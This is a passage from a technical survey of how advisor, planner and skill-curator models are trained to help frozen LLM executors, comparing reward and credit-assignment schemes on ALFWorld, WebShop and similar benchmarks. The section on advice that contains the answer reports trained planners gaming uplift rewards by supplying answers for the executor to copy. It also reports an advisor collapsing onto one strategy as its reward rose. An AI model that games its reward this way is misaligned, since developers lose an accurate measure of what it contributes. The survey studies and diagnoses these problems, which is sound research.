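The trained Mentor also wrote better skills than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. With the 4B executor on AppWorld, accuracy was 35.1% using SkillMentor's skills and 33.5% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Removing the reward for finding tasks lowered SkillMentor's accuracy to 29.2%, and removing the reward for skills lowered it to 30.3%.

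The second attempt is a weak test of an individual skill. SkillMentor selects the task partly because the executor has just done badly on it, and some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose the executor succeeds half the time on a task and happens to fail its first attempt. A useless skill then has a 50% chance of appearing to fix the failure, and at least one of eight useless candidates will appear to do so 99.6% of the time. Training is less affected, because all eight candidates share the same $s_{\text{old}}$, which cancels in the group comparison. Repeated runs would be most valuable when deciding which skills to admit to the library.

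Bao and colleagues also present five failed tasks that the executor completed after receiving a skill, but they do not report how often it would have succeeded on a second attempt without the skill. The benchmark results are better evidence that the library as a whole helps. SkillMentor can delete skills, but only those whose success rate in use falls below 5%.

Skills written for weaker executors transferred well to stronger ones. The 4B executor reached 35.2% on AppWorld with skills written for a 2B model, about the same as with skills written for it. With skills written for the 9B model it reached only 31.3%, probably because a stronger executor fails in fewer ways, which makes the resulting skill library narrower.

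### Advisors trained directly on outcomes

Asawa and colleagues' method, Advisor Models, uses GRPO to train the advisor on the final reward of a single executor run rather than on uplift. They also tested a three-step version in which the executor makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the executor revises its answer. Developers can generate the first attempts once and reuse them throughout training, which removes one source of executor noise from the comparison between pieces of advice.

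The three-step version worked better on tax calculations. GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. Poor advice can therefore lower accuracy, and 12.8 points of the 24.8-point gain from training only made up for that loss. GEPA, a method that searches for one fixed prompt for all tasks, reached 58.4%.

For longer tasks, the advisor writes new advice after every five actions by the executor. Asawa and colleagues tested this on software bugs, with a reward of 0 for an unresolved bug and between 0.5 and 1 for a resolved one, depending on speed. They first removed bugs that the unaided executor had failed to fix in five attempts, which left 56 of 100 for training. The executor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed 61.2% of the test bugs on its own, in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it fixed 52.6% in 13.7 steps. With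 the trained advisor, it again fixed 61.2%, in 14.4 steps. Because credit was broadcast to all the advice in a run, we can't tell from these results which pieces of advice helped.

The largest effects came from teaching the advisor hidden preferences. In one test, each of five users wanted reviews of a particular length, and the advisor had to learn the lengths from rewards. The average reward with GPT-4o mini reached 0.94 out of 1. Executor noise probably mattered little here, because advice to write 10 words instead of 1,000 changes the reward far more than the executor's choice of wording does.

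Trained advisors also helped executors from other companies. On the review task, an advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised the reward of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 0.43 to 0.84. The benefit was smaller when the new executor already knew more. On translation from Kalamang, an advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised that model's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but raised GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, training an advisor for GPT-4o mini brought no significant gain, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to the advisor having nothing useful to add.

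### Learning advice from past failures

Koyluoglu avoids reinforcement learning by working out which advice would help before training the advisor. A strong model first studies the frozen executor's failures on training tasks and writes a short list of general strategies and a longer list of specific fixes. The executor then attempts every training task with every strategy. Given the correct answers and all the attempts, a teacher model selects the advice that would have helped most. Finally, a small advisor learns to produce the same advice from the task alone.

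| Task | Executor | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance (financial research) | Samaya AI's research agent | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| WebShop (score out of 100) | Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 63.4 |
| BIRD | Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| ExpertLongBench (long expert documents) | Qwen3-4B | 49.7% | 54.5% |

The financial agent's cost rose from \$0.93 to \$1.14 per query. Its own high-effort setting cost \$1.81 and scored 56.0%.

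In finance, giving the agent the same strategy for every question achieved much of the benefit of tailored advice. In a second test that counted only the essential requirements, the agent scored 53.9% without advice, 57.9% with the fixed strategy and 59.9% with the trained advisor, so the fixed strategy provided two-thirds of the gain. Each result comes from a single evaluation run.

Koyluoglu tried to improve the financial advisor further with GRPO, but the advisor's score fell from 59.9% to 58.4%. This is weak evidence about training on outcomes, because the reward measured agreement with the teacher's advice and was computed without running the executor. In the first version of this experiment, the reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 while the advisor learned to recommend the same strategy for almost every question.

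Picking the strategy that worked is still credit assignment, and the method does it from one noisy run per strategy. When several strategies scored equally on WebShop, labelling the task "no special strategy" produced a better advisor than labelling it with the quickest strategy.

### When the executor ignores the advice

If the executor sometimes ignores the advice, the gap in success rates between good and bad advice shrinks. Suppose it follows the advice in half of its attempts and otherwise succeeds 60% of the time. The success rates of 70% and 50% in the first example then become 65% and 55%. The advice's share of the variance drops from 4% to 1%, and detecting the difference takes about four times as many attempts.

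An advisor also receives almost no training signal if the executor almost never calls it. Asawa and colleagues found that leading models, used as executors, rarely called the advisor when the choice was left to them. Calling the advisor at fixed intervals avoids this problem, but its advice may still have no effect on what the executor does.

More specific wording can help. On WebShop, Koyluoglu found that telling a small executor to inspect all the option buttons and click the required ones had no effect, but telling it exactly which button to click, such as the one for a particular size, raised the score by 8.9 points on validation tasks. The position of the advice also matters a little. Si and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 succeeded on 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks when the plan was part of the task instruction and 82.4% when it appeared among the environment's observations.

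An executor that follows advice more closely does not always get better results. On BIRD, most of the harm from advice came from the executor applying a suggestion where it did not fit, for example by adding an unnecessary table to a query. An executor that can reject bad advice is safer to use, but it makes the advising model harder to train.

### When the advice contains the answer

The planner's most effective advice may be the answer itself. If the planner solves the problem and writes down the result, the uplift will be high even though the executor only copies it. Neither the outcome nor the uplift shows whether the planner supplied the answer or gave guidance that helped the executor do its own work.

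The mathematics results for TraceLift suggest that this happens. When the three trained planners answered the problems alone, each scored within one point of its result with the executor. Han and colleagues conclude that training for the executor did not damage the planners' own ability, but the result also suggests that the executor contributed little. In one example, the planner's trace works through the arithmetic to the final answer, 9,901. The quality score for mathematics has no criterion that discourages giving away the answer, although the score for code discourages traces that give away the finished program.

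Other systems show milder versions of the same behaviour. When a user wanted ten-word reviews, the advisor trained by Asawa and colleagues included a complete sample review of about that length in its advice. One of SkillMentor's published skills for switching off alarms lists the exact names of the alarms to keep. SkillMentor tests each skill on the task that inspired it, so such details raise the reward even if they don't help with other tasks.

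An executor that copies the planner's answer does no harm if only the final answer matters and the planner is good at finding it, though the developer could save money by removing the executor. Copying becomes a problem when the executor is supposed to be the stronger model, because a planner that has learned to supply answers may pass on its own mistakes. A simple way to check for copying is to run the planner alone, as Han and colleagues did.

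Koyluoglu faced a more direct risk of leaks because the teacher sees the correct answers. The teacher can therefore choose only from fixed lists of general fixes, which contain no names, dates or values from individual tasks. Specific details, such as a shirt size on WebShop, have to come from the task itself. This prevents leaks but also limits how much the advice can help. On BIRD, the most useful advice would name the right tables and columns, but the fixed lists cannot include them and the advisor does not see the database's structure. The advisor achieved only about 27% of the gain that came from rerunning the best strategy for each question.

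## Editing a skill library for a frozen agent

A skill curator's work is tested later than a planner's or an advisor's. The curator edits its library after the frozen executor has finished a task, so an edit cannot affect the task that prompted it. The edit matters only if a later task calls for it and a search of the library finds it. Suppose the executor fails to heat an apple because it keeps opening and closing the microwave, and the curator writes a skill about heating. The next four tasks involve lamps and soap. The skill is first tested on the fifth, when the executor has to heat an egg, and by then the curator has made four more rounds of edits.

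Crediting each edit with only the current task's reward misses any benefit to later tasks. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) credits memory maintenance this way and acknowledges this limitation. The reward has to cover several tasks to capture delayed effects.

### Training on streams of related tasks

Ouyang and colleagues' SkillOS treats a whole stream of tasks as one rollout. The library starts empty. Before each task, a keyword search picks up to five skills and adds them to the executor's prompt. After the task, the curator reads the transcript, the executor's own verdict on whether it succeeded, and the retrieved skills. It can then insert, update or delete skills. Each skill is a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and instructions.

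Each training stream contains either ten ALFWorld household tasks of the same type, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or five to twelve mathematics problems that draw on similar concepts. The curator goes through each stream eight times and builds a separate library each time. The curator and the frozen agent both start as Qwen3-8B, and training changes only the curator.

The reward for a stream of $T$ tasks combines four scores:

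$$R = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{short}}, \qquad r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}].$$

The first task does not count because the library is still empty. The second score, $r_{\text{valid}}$, is the share of editing commands that run without errors. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, scores the quality of the edits. $r_{\text{short}}$ rewards a library that is short relative to the text the curator reads.

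This reward is finer than pass or fail. With ten tasks, $r_{\text{task}}$ alone has ten possible values, so the eight rollouts should rarely all tie unless the executor nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. But the other scores can outweigh the outcome. Raising the share of valid commands by ten percentage points adds 0.10 to the reward, almost as much as the 0.11 for solving one more task.

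As in GRPO, the training code subtracts the mean reward of the eight rollouts, though it does not divide by their standard deviation. Every edit in the stream then receives the same advantage. The judge scores the quality of each round of edits separately, but the reward includes only the average of these scores over the stream.

### How much one edit can change the reward

Suppose a skill for heating objects raises the executor's success rate on heating tasks from 50% to 70%, and the curator writes it after the first task. If the other nine tasks also involve heating, $r_{\text{task}}$ rises by 0.20 on average. If the stream mixes ALFWorld's six task types equally, only 1.5 of the nine involve heating on average, and $r_{\text{task}}$ rises by about 0.03. In both cases, $r_{\text{task}}$ has a standard deviation of about 0.17 from chance, assuming the tasks are independent, so detecting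 the effect in the mixed stream, which is six times smaller, takes about 36 times as many rollouts.

A skill's effect on the reward also depends on when it is written. The same skill written after the ninth task can help with only one more task, and it raises the reward by 0.02. The tenth round of edits can't affect any outcome, yet it gets the same advantage as the first. Each edit also receives credit for tasks the executor finished before the edit existed, which adds noise, as in Snake. SkillOS records the outcome of every task, so it could avoid this by crediting each edit only with later outcomes, but it does not.

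The differences between possible edits can also shrink as the delay grows. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) trains a model that repeatedly rewrites a short memory during a game with recipes, and scores six candidates for each rewrite. The median gap between the best and worst candidates was 0.6 to 0.8 nats (a unit of log-probability) in the first phase of the data, but 0.23 to 0.27 nats with a delay of ten or more rewrites.

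### What the trained curator achieved

The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each executor completed. Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator with Qwen3-8B as the executor and used the same curator in every row.

| Executor | No library | Untrained curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 | 68.6 |
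| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.2 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

With Qwen3-8B as the executor, the untrained curator added 5.2 points and training added another 8.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote less useful skills for this small executor than the untrained 8-billion-parameter curator. Its skills were almost as useful as the trained curator's when Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the executor.

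Early in training, the curator mostly inserted new skills. Later it updated existing ones more often, while deletions remained rare. Its early additions were often general tips, and later ones more often explained what to do when a step failed.

Training on random streams instead of related tasks lowered success with Qwen3-8B from 61.2% to 57.3%, the largest drop among the ablations. Removing the quality score lowered it to 58.6%, and removing the reward for brevity lowered it to 60.0%. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs of the full system, so the ranking is uncertain, although the calculation above predicts a benefit from related tasks. Ouyang and colleagues did not test the system without the task outcome or with finer credit, so it is unclear how much the curator learned from delayed outcomes and how much from the scores for valid and well-written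 edits.

### EASE: updating only on edits that could have mattered

When *EASE* tested SkillOS curators with the executors they had trained with, only 48.6% of new or modified skills came up in a search during the next 20 tasks. Broadcast credit rewards or penalises the other edits for outcomes they could not have influenced. EASE keeps the four-part reward and the eight rollouts per stream but uses two tests, called gates, to decide which edits to learn from.

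The retrieval gate checks whether the edit could have changed what the executor read. Let $S_j$ be the library before task $j$, and $S_j^{-t}$ the same library with the edit after task $t$ undone. The set $K_{t,j}$ contains the old and new versions of the skills that this edit changed, leaving out any that the curator has changed again since. Then

$$h_{t,j} = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{a search of } S_j \text{ or } S_j^{-t} \text{ returns a skill in } K_{t,j}\big], \qquad Z_t = \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} h_{t,j}.$$

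An edit passes if $Z_t > 0$. The search of $S_j^{-t}$ is needed for deletions because a deleted skill cannot appear in the current library, but deleting it mattered if the search would otherwise have returned it.

The behavioural gate checks whether the executor acted differently. For each training task and executor, the researchers record four runs without any skills. If $a_j$ is the sequence of actions in the run with skills and $\tilde a_j^{(1)},\dots,\tilde a_j^{(4)}$ are the sequences without them, the deviation is

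$$D_j = \max\left(0,\; \frac14\sum_{r=1}^{4} d\big(a_j,\tilde a_j^{(r)}\big) - \frac16\sum_{r<r'} d\big(\tilde a_j^{(r)},\tilde a_j^{(r')}\big)\right).$$

Here $d$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The second term subtracts the executor's ordinary variation. If the run with skills has an average distance of 0.60 from the four others, and those have an average distance of 0.45 from each other, then $D_j = 0.15$. The threshold is 0.05, so the edits that pass both gates in rollout $n$ are

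$$\mathcal M_n = \big\{t : Z_t > 0 \text{ and } D_j > 0.05 \text{ for some later task } j \text{ with } h_{t,j}=1\big\}.$$

The update then covers only these edits:

$$\underset{n\in\mathcal I}{\text{mean}}\;\;\underset{t\in\mathcal M_n}{\text{mean}}\;\;\bar\ell_{n,t}, \qquad \bar\ell_{n,t} = \frac{\ell_{n,t,1} + \dots + \ell_{n,t,L_{n,t}}}{L_{n,t}}.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of rollouts with at least one admitted edit, $L_{n,t}$ is the number of tokens the curator wrote after task $t$, and $\ell_{n,t,k}$ is the clipped contribution of one token, as in Flow-GRPO. The advantage in $\ell_{n,t,k}$ still comes from the whole stream, but this time it is divided by the standard deviation. If three of ten rounds of edits pass, those three all get the stream's advantage and the other seven contribute nothing.

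Removing both gates lowered success on ALFWorld by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor. Restoring the retrieval gate alone recovered 3.5 to 4.4 of those points, and adding the behavioural gate recovered another 1.3 to 2.1. A random mask that admitted the same share of edits did no better than no mask. Any mask leaves fewer edits in the update and gives each one more weight. Since the random mask did this too without helping, the benefit must come from which edits the gates select.

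With EASE, 66.7% of new or modified skills appeared in a later search. Part of this increase may reflect a smaller library, which held 34 skills on average, compared with 58 under SkillOS. Each search returns at most five skills, so a skill is more likely to appear when the library is smaller.

The gates also introduce a bias, because whether an edit passes depends on the edit itself. Suppose the curator chooses equally often among three skills. The first has such a vague description that the search never finds it, and the executor succeeds 50% of the time. The second raises this to 55%, and the third to 75%. The average is 60%, so their credits should be $-10$, $-5$ and $+15$ points. The retrieval gate changes the first credit to zero, which ranks a skill the executor never sees above one that helps a little. The best skill still ranks first, and in the experiments the reduction in noise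 evidently outweighed this distortion.

### Why passing the gates does not prove influence

The executor may ignore a skill it receives, so EASE adds the behavioural gate. The gate compares a run that had up to five skills with runs that had none, so if one skill changes the executor's behaviour, the edits behind the others can pass too. The gate also measures only how much the actions differ, and bad advice can change them as much as good advice.

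Some edits will pass by luck, because the formula subtracts only the average variation between runs. A single run can exceed the threshold even if the skills had no effect, and an edit needs to exceed it on only one later task to pass. If a useless skill had a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold each time, it would pass 83% of the time after five retrievals. *EASE* therefore describes the gates as approximate attribution rather than exact causal credit.

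Records of when an executor reads a skill can also leave a gain unexplained. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) keeps both curator and executor frozen and admits a skill only if the executor does better with it in paired test runs. In one experiment, which randomly reversed 20% of the success labels during these tests, Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 40.5% to 47.6%. That is about 30 more successes in 420 attempts, but the executor opened a skill's full text in only 28 of those attempts. Even if all 28 had changed from failure to success as a result, they would not account for the whole gain. The short summaries that the executor sees before opening a skill may have helped, or some of the gain may be chance.

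*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of evidence. It trains a memory manager using records of which entries an agent retrieved and cited, along with tests of the effect of deleting entries. Credit based on the deletion tests worked better on two benchmarks than credit based on the records alone, although the records covered more cases.

### Testing an edit by undoing it

The most direct test of an edit is to run the same task with two versions of the library that differ only in that edit. *EASE* did this after training, with 200 pairs of runs per executor on ALFWorld. Its edits raised success by an average of 2.67 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for edits by SkillOS curators, or 16 additional successes against 10 over 600 pairs. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, although EASE's edits also did better on ScienceWorld and WebShop.

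Unlike the gates, this test can show that an edit was harmful or made no difference. But it measures only a local effect, so if an early skill gives the curator a good starting point for a later one, undoing the early skill in the finished library will not reveal that contribution. The test also takes a lot of compute to use in training. Checking each edit against every later task in a ten-task stream would add 45 executor runs to the original ten.

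In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) make the test practical by checking each edit immediately on one related task. Their curator, Skill-α, proposes eight edits to the same skill. A frozen GPT-4o attempts the task once with the old skill and once with each new version. An edit receives a reward of 1 if it scores higher than the old skill and 0 otherwise. Leaving the skill unchanged receives 1 if none of the proposed edits improves on it.

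On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 33.3% of the time without skills and 55.8% with the trained curator's skills. When Shen and colleagues used only the new version's score instead of the comparison, the success rate was 46.7%, little better than the 44.2% they reached with imitation before reinforcement learning.

Subtracting the old skill's score cannot explain this difference, because all eight edits share that score, so it would cancel within the group, as it does for uplift. The reward also doesn't depend on how much worse an edit makes the result. A curator trained on the plain score, which does penalise such damage, mostly learned to leave skills alone. Skill-α may have kept editing because its reward lacks this penalty. Its reward still doesn't measure an edit's effect on later tasks, and Shen and colleagues name longer-term signals as future work.

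A related method does cover the full delay, in a setting where each test is cheap. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, train a model to rewrite a short memory as it works through the $N$ parts of a long document. A frozen reader uses the memory to extract information from each part. If $F_{t,j}$ is the reader's score on part $j$ with the memory from step $t$, the value of rewrite $t$ is

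$$\text{gain}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N}\big(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\big).$$

Each rewrite receives its own gain plus the gains of all later rewrites, because it affects what they have to work with. Most terms in this sum cancel, which leaves

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} F_{k,k} - \sum_{j=t}^{N} F_{t-1,j}.$$

The first sum is the reader's actual score from part $t$ onwards. The second is what it would have scored with the old memory and no further rewrites. The old memory exists before the model writes the new one, so subtracting the second sum leaves the expected gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a state value does. In a test with an untrained memory writer, this subtraction reduced the variance of the gradient by 24.9% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%).

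Only this reward consistently beat reading without any memory; the final document score alone and the actual later scores without the subtraction did not. The method would be much harder to apply to a skill library, because each $F_{t,j}$ would require the executor to attempt an entire task, with up to 50 actions in EASE's version of ALFWorld.

### How far a curator's training carries over to other executors

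*SkillOS* and *EASE* seem to disagree about whether a curator trained with one executor works with another. In *SkillOS*, the curator trained with Qwen3-8B helped all three executors it had not trained with. *EASE* trained a separate SkillOS curator with each of three executors and tested each curator with all three executors. The table shows the average score over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop.

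| Curator trained with | Qwen3-8B as executor | Qwen3-32B as executor | GPT-OSS-120B as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 32.6 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8 | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| All three (EASE) | 43.1 | 53.6 | 56.6 |

On individual benchmarks, mismatched curators scored 2.3 to 10.0 points below the matched one. Qwen3-8B scored 31.8 with the curator trained with GPT-OSS-120B, slightly below the 32.6 it scored without a library. The drop came from ScienceWorld and WebShop. On ALFWorld, the same pair scored 41.1, slightly above the 39.6 without a library.

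The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues compared a transferred curator mainly with no library and with untrained curators. They did not train a curator with Qwen3-32B or Gemini, so they could not measure how much better a matched curator would have been. In the table above, the curator trained with Qwen3-8B also helps both larger executors but falls well short of the matched curators.

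The direction of transfer also differs. SkillOS moved its curator only from a small executor to stronger ones, whereas the one harmful combination in EASE was a transfer from the largest executor to the smallest.

It is less certain how much a mismatched curator lowers the score. For Qwen3-32B on WebShop, *EASE* reports 44.7 with the curator trained on Qwen3-8B and 49.3 with the matched one. Ouyang and colleagues report 49.2 with the Qwen3-8B curator, which would reduce the gap to 0.1. Still, the matched curator was the best of the three in all nine combinations of executor and benchmark, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

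One reason for the mismatch is that a weaker executor may be unable to follow a skill that suits a stronger one. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strong models fill in steps that a skill leaves out, while weak models skip them. Rewriting skills for a particular weak model raised its pass rate and also helped the strong one. Shang and Yang saw something similar when a 27-billion-parameter curator wrote skills for an 8-billion-parameter executor. Small gains in the first tests disappeared in larger ones. When the small model wrote rules for the large one, they mostly covered things the large model already did, or were too narrow to help.

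A finished library can transfer to another model even when this kind of joint work fails. Skills that the 27-billion-parameter model had written and tested for its own use raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40.5% to 46.2%. Small tests may explain part of the contrast, since a gain of 5.7 percentage points is less than half a task in a round of eight.

Skills do not always help the model that produced them. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills developed by a 4-billion-parameter model lowered its score on OfficeQA from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested many pairs of skill-writing and skill-using models and found that skills reduced performance in 25% of cases overall and 47% on ALFWorld.

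The credit an edit receives depends on which executor is used to measure it. A detailed checklist might raise one model's success rate by ten points and lower another's by ten because it distracts the second model from a better routine. Training would then reward the checklist with the first model and penalise it with the second, correctly in both cases. If training used both models without information about which one was in use, the two effects would average to zero.

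*EASE* tested this kind of pooled training. On ALFWorld, a single curator trained with all three executors scored 47.5, 60.2 and 64.5, below the matched SkillOS curators at 50.0, 66.3 and 69.6, even though it had both gates. Telling the curator each executor's name, size and similar details raised the scores to 49.3, 64.8 and 68.2. Adding a summary of the executor's last 16 tasks, including how often the environment rejected its actions and how many steps it took, raised them to 55.0, 69.7 and 73.1.

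The curator also has this summary for an executor it has never worked with, once that executor has done its first task. EASE's average scores were 2.1 to 3.8 points higher than the SkillOS curators' with Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which took part in training. The researchers gave SkillOS an advantage in this comparison by using whichever of its three curators had scored highest on each benchmark.

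## Estimating how good each intermediate state was

Group comparisons work best for the first decision, because all rollouts of a task start in the same state. If an advisor writes only once, before the executor starts, the group's average reward is the right baseline. But when a planner makes many decisions, its rollouts reach different states. By the third turn, one may have the right architect's name and another the wrong one, so comparing their rewards mixes the quality of the latest decision with the quality of the state before it. Several methods therefore replace the task-wide average with an estimate of the expected reward from the current state.

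### A good decision in a bad state

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a rollout's credit at turn $t$ into three parts:

$$R - V(s_1) = \underbrace{V(s_t) - V(s_1)}_{\text{inherited state}} + \underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this decision}} + \underbrace{R - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{everything later}}.$$

Suppose the executor has returned the wrong name for the architect, which lowers the chance of success to 0.10. Half the time, the planner asks for an independent second source and succeeds with probability 0.18. Otherwise it accepts the name and succeeds with probability 0.02. Asking for the source is the better decision, with a true advantage of $+0.08$. But the task succeeds half the time across all rollouts, so with eight rollouts the average broadcast credit for this decision is $\tfrac78(0.18-0.50) = -0.28$, whereas the careless shortcut in the state with the right name received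 a credit of $+0.31$.

Li, Cao and colleagues call the effect of the inherited state a bias and warn that it can reverse the update. With plain broadcast credit, the effect cancels over enough rollouts, as before, and accepting the wrong name gets an even lower average credit of $-0.42$. But a batch contains only a few visits to any particular state. If the only rollout with the wrong name asks for a second source and fails, the update discourages asking.

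Subtracting the correct state value changes the credit in this state from $\pm 0.5$ to $+0.9$ for a success and $-0.1$ for a failure. The good decision still fails 82% of the time, but each penalty is only a fifth as large, and the average credit is $0.18 \times 0.9 - 0.82 \times 0.1 = +0.08$, the true advantage. If $G$ rollouts share a state, their mean reward can replace the state value, so it need not be known in advance. Subtracting this mean gives the true advantage on average, scaled by the usual factor $(G-1)/G$.

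RTPO gets such rollouts by running fresh continuations from each turn, which the next section covers. On eight mathematics and search benchmarks, it averaged 61.7, compared with 53.7 for GRPO. But RTPO also trains the model on the same context it had during the rollout. In a comparison that isolated credit assignment by giving every method the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, and ARPO, which also branches rollouts, averaged 78.2%. Much of the gain over GRPO may therefore have come from the matching contexts.

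### GiGPO: comparing decisions made in the same state

GiGPO looks for shared states in the rollouts that training has already collected:

1. The agent attempts one task eight times from the same starting point.
2. The training code finds states that occur more than once, whether in different rollouts or in the same one.
3. For each visit, it computes a discounted return, $\gamma^{T_i-t}R_i$ with $\gamma<1$, which is smaller when success is further away.
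4. It subtracts the mean return of all visits to that state. One version also divides by their standard deviation.
5. It adds the result to the rollout's ordinary group-relative advantage.

Without the division, the credit for a decision is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + \omega\big(\gamma^{T_i-t}R_i - \bar R(s_{i,t})\big),$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the mean discounted return over all visits to $s$, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments.

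*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* illustrates this with a page of search results on WebShop. In one rollout, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and eventually fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.86 for clicking the wrong item, 0.95 for clicking the right item and 0 for clicking "next page". Subtracting their mean gives $+0.25$, $+0.35$ and $-0.60$. The right item gets the most credit, but the wrong one still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without discounting, both item clicks would get the same credit.

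GiGPO reduces the influence of the inherited state but doesn't remove it, because the ordinary advantage is still part of the credit. If we ignore discounting and small-group effects, the average credit is $2A(s_t,a_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_1)$. In the library example, asking for a second source would therefore still get negative credit, $0.16 - 0.40 = -0.24$.

The ordinary advantage is meant to provide a signal in states that occur only once. In the original GiGPO experiments, removing it hurt performance substantially on every task. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that removing it made almost no difference on ALFWorld (91.4% without it and 90.9% with it) or WebShop (73.2% and 73.8%), but lowered success on Sokoban from 76.9% to 62.5%.

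In the original experiments, GiGPO without the division by the standard deviation beat GRPO by about 13 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

These gains depend on states recurring. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. On ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because an untrained agent often goes in circles. Early in training, over 20% of the groups of visits to the same state contained ten or more visits. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight, or roughly one per rollout.

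### Matching the history as well as the state

Two agents can reach the same page after very different histories. One may already have checked the architect's name, while the other has only guessed it. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, therefore compare each decision within several nested groups. The largest contains all visits to the same current state. The next requires the previous state to match as well, and so on, up to $K$ previous states. The method, HGPO, takes a weighted average of the resulting advantages:

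$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}(j+1)^\alpha}.$$

With $K=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest match counts most.

He et al. present this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Matching more of the history makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer rollouts to compare. The estimates are correlated because the groups overlap and every estimate contains the same rollout's reward. The paper's variance formula ignores this correlation and adds up the groups' variances, so it makes averaging look more effective than it is.

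The bias is also less harmful than it appears, because an error that depends only on the history is the same for every decision the agent might make next. It therefore cancels on average, like the effect of an inherited state. It may not cancel when a rollout returns to a state, because the first decision there affects a later return in its own baseline. Much of HGPO's benefit probably comes from reducing noise, but that benefit can still be large. In the ALFWorld results reported earlier, HGPO beat GiGPO by about six points with the smaller model.

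Strict matching leaves many decisions without a useful comparison. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) found that history-matched comparisons gave no signal for 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld. Either no other visit matched, or all the matching visits had the same return.

ProGPO adds a second signal, the change in estimated state value from one step to the next, $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. Each $\hat V$ combines the mean returns of groups that match different amounts of history. Groups with more visits and less varied returns count more. For rarely visited states, ProGPO also uses returns from states that the model represents similarly. Its success rate was 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 87.8% and 67.6% for the best of GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO. A weakness of the weighting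 of groups is that three visits that all fail have no measured variance, so they can count heavily despite being weak evidence.

With a frozen executor, a change in state value would include the luck of the executor's reply. When the planner chooses the history page and gets the right name back, that luck accounts for half of the $+0.40$ change. An accurate estimate would at least exclude everything that happened before the decision or after the reply.

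### GraphGPO: scoring steps by distance from success

Cheng and colleagues merge all the rollouts of a task into one graph, where each distinct state is a point and each step is an arrow to the next state. If a failed rollout and a successful one both pass through the same useful state, the graph shows that the failed rollout's early steps were sound. In early training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed rollouts brought the agent closer to the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful rollouts did not.

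Their method, GraphGPO, finds the smallest number of steps $d(s)$ from each state to success and scores each step by where it leads:

$$d(s) = \min_{s \to s'}\big(1+d(s')\big), \qquad r(s,a,s') = \omega^{\,1+d(s')}.$$

Here $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Success has distance 0, and a state with no observed route to success gets a distance one more than the largest in the graph. The training code standardises the scores of all steps leaving the same state, then adds the rollout's ordinary advantage, as in GiGPO.

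Cheng and colleagues trained all three methods below themselves. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model | Sokoban, 3B vision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 67.1 |
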